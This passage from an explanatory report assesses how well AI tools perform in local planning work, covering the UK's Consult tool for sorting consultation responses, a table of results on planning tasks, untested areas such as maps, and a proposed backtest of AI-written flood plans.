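If the AI made 100 assignments and the reviewers kept 76 of them and added 24 that it had missed, precision and recall would both be 0.76, and so would F1. The ranking of themes can stay the same after that many corrections because the mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 110 of Saltmere's 230 comments are about the view of the river, 60 about the cost and 15 about parking. The AI could put dozens of comments under the wrong theme without changing the order.

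Consult's result is strong evidence that it can show a council what most people care about, but much weaker evidence that it can find every objection that could change the plan. Even a correct ranking would put the one comment about the nursing home at the bottom of the list or leave it out.

The test also wasn't blind. The Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports that the reviewers saw the AI's choices and corrected them, with a median review time of 23 seconds. At that speed, a reviewer may accept a plausible theme that she would not have chosen herself. The F1 score is therefore probably higher than it would have been if officials had sorted the responses without seeing the AI's choices.

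After the test, the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response. Officials would still review the themes and could search the responses through a dashboard. They can hardly avoid some shortcut like this when a consultation draws 100,000 responses. Reading a random sample would show how often the tool makes mistakes, but would rarely find a fact that only one person mentioned. Officials could find more of these facts by also reading every response that fits none of the main themes.

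### Where agreement is high and where it is low

The table gives the best available result for each task with a measurement. The percentages are not comparable between rows because they measure different things.

| Task | Model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer planners' exam questions | Qwen2-70B, 2025 | Examination key | 62% to 71%, with a pass mark of 60% |
| Answer questions about planning scenarios | Claude Haiku 4.5, tested by June 2026 | Set answers and five experts | About 84%, with no human score |
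| Find out whether a plan covers a topic | GPT-4o, early 2025 | Two scorers and a reviewer | About 72% agreement |
| Grade how well the plan covers it | GPT-4o, early 2025 | Two scorers and a reviewer | 62% agreement |
| Help residents write proposals | Llama 3.3, April 2026 | Two officers and a researcher | 1.6 to 1.7 points higher out of 10 |
| Sort consultation responses | Consult, 2025 | Officials correcting the AI | F1 of 0.76 and nearly the same ranking |

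AI did best when the answer was short and settled, or when a council needed only an overall ranking. It did worse at judging quality. The wetland study shows this most clearly because it used the same model and plans throughout. With the optimised prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.73 for recognising that a topic was absent, but only about 0.50 for both "partly met" and "fully met".

Newer models would probably do better on most of these tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and more than a year old, and it already answers most of the planning questions correctly. It is less clear how much better newer models would be at grading plans, where human scorers also struggle with badly organised documents. A council could test this by having a current model score the Nebraska plans, since Lin and colleagues have published the human scores and their prompts.

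These studies leave out several parts of planning. The models in the wetland study couldn't see the maps, and no other study tested whether AI can read or draw maps correctly. None compared AI with engineers on questions such as how high to build an embankment or how much it would cost to move a street. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) explored whether GPT-4 can score local climate policies against quality-of-life criteria, but they intended the scores as a starting point for discussion.

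Above all, none of the studies gave planners and AI the same brief for a real place and had experts compare the finished plans without knowing who wrote them. Saltmere would need such a test before it relied on AI for the proposal itself. A group of councils could start with old cases, giving a model the surveys, budget and laws that a town had in 2010 and having it write a flood plan. They could then compare this plan with the one the town's planners wrote and with the floods since. They would have to choose towns whose later floods hardly appear in print, because otherwise the model's training data might show which streets flooded.
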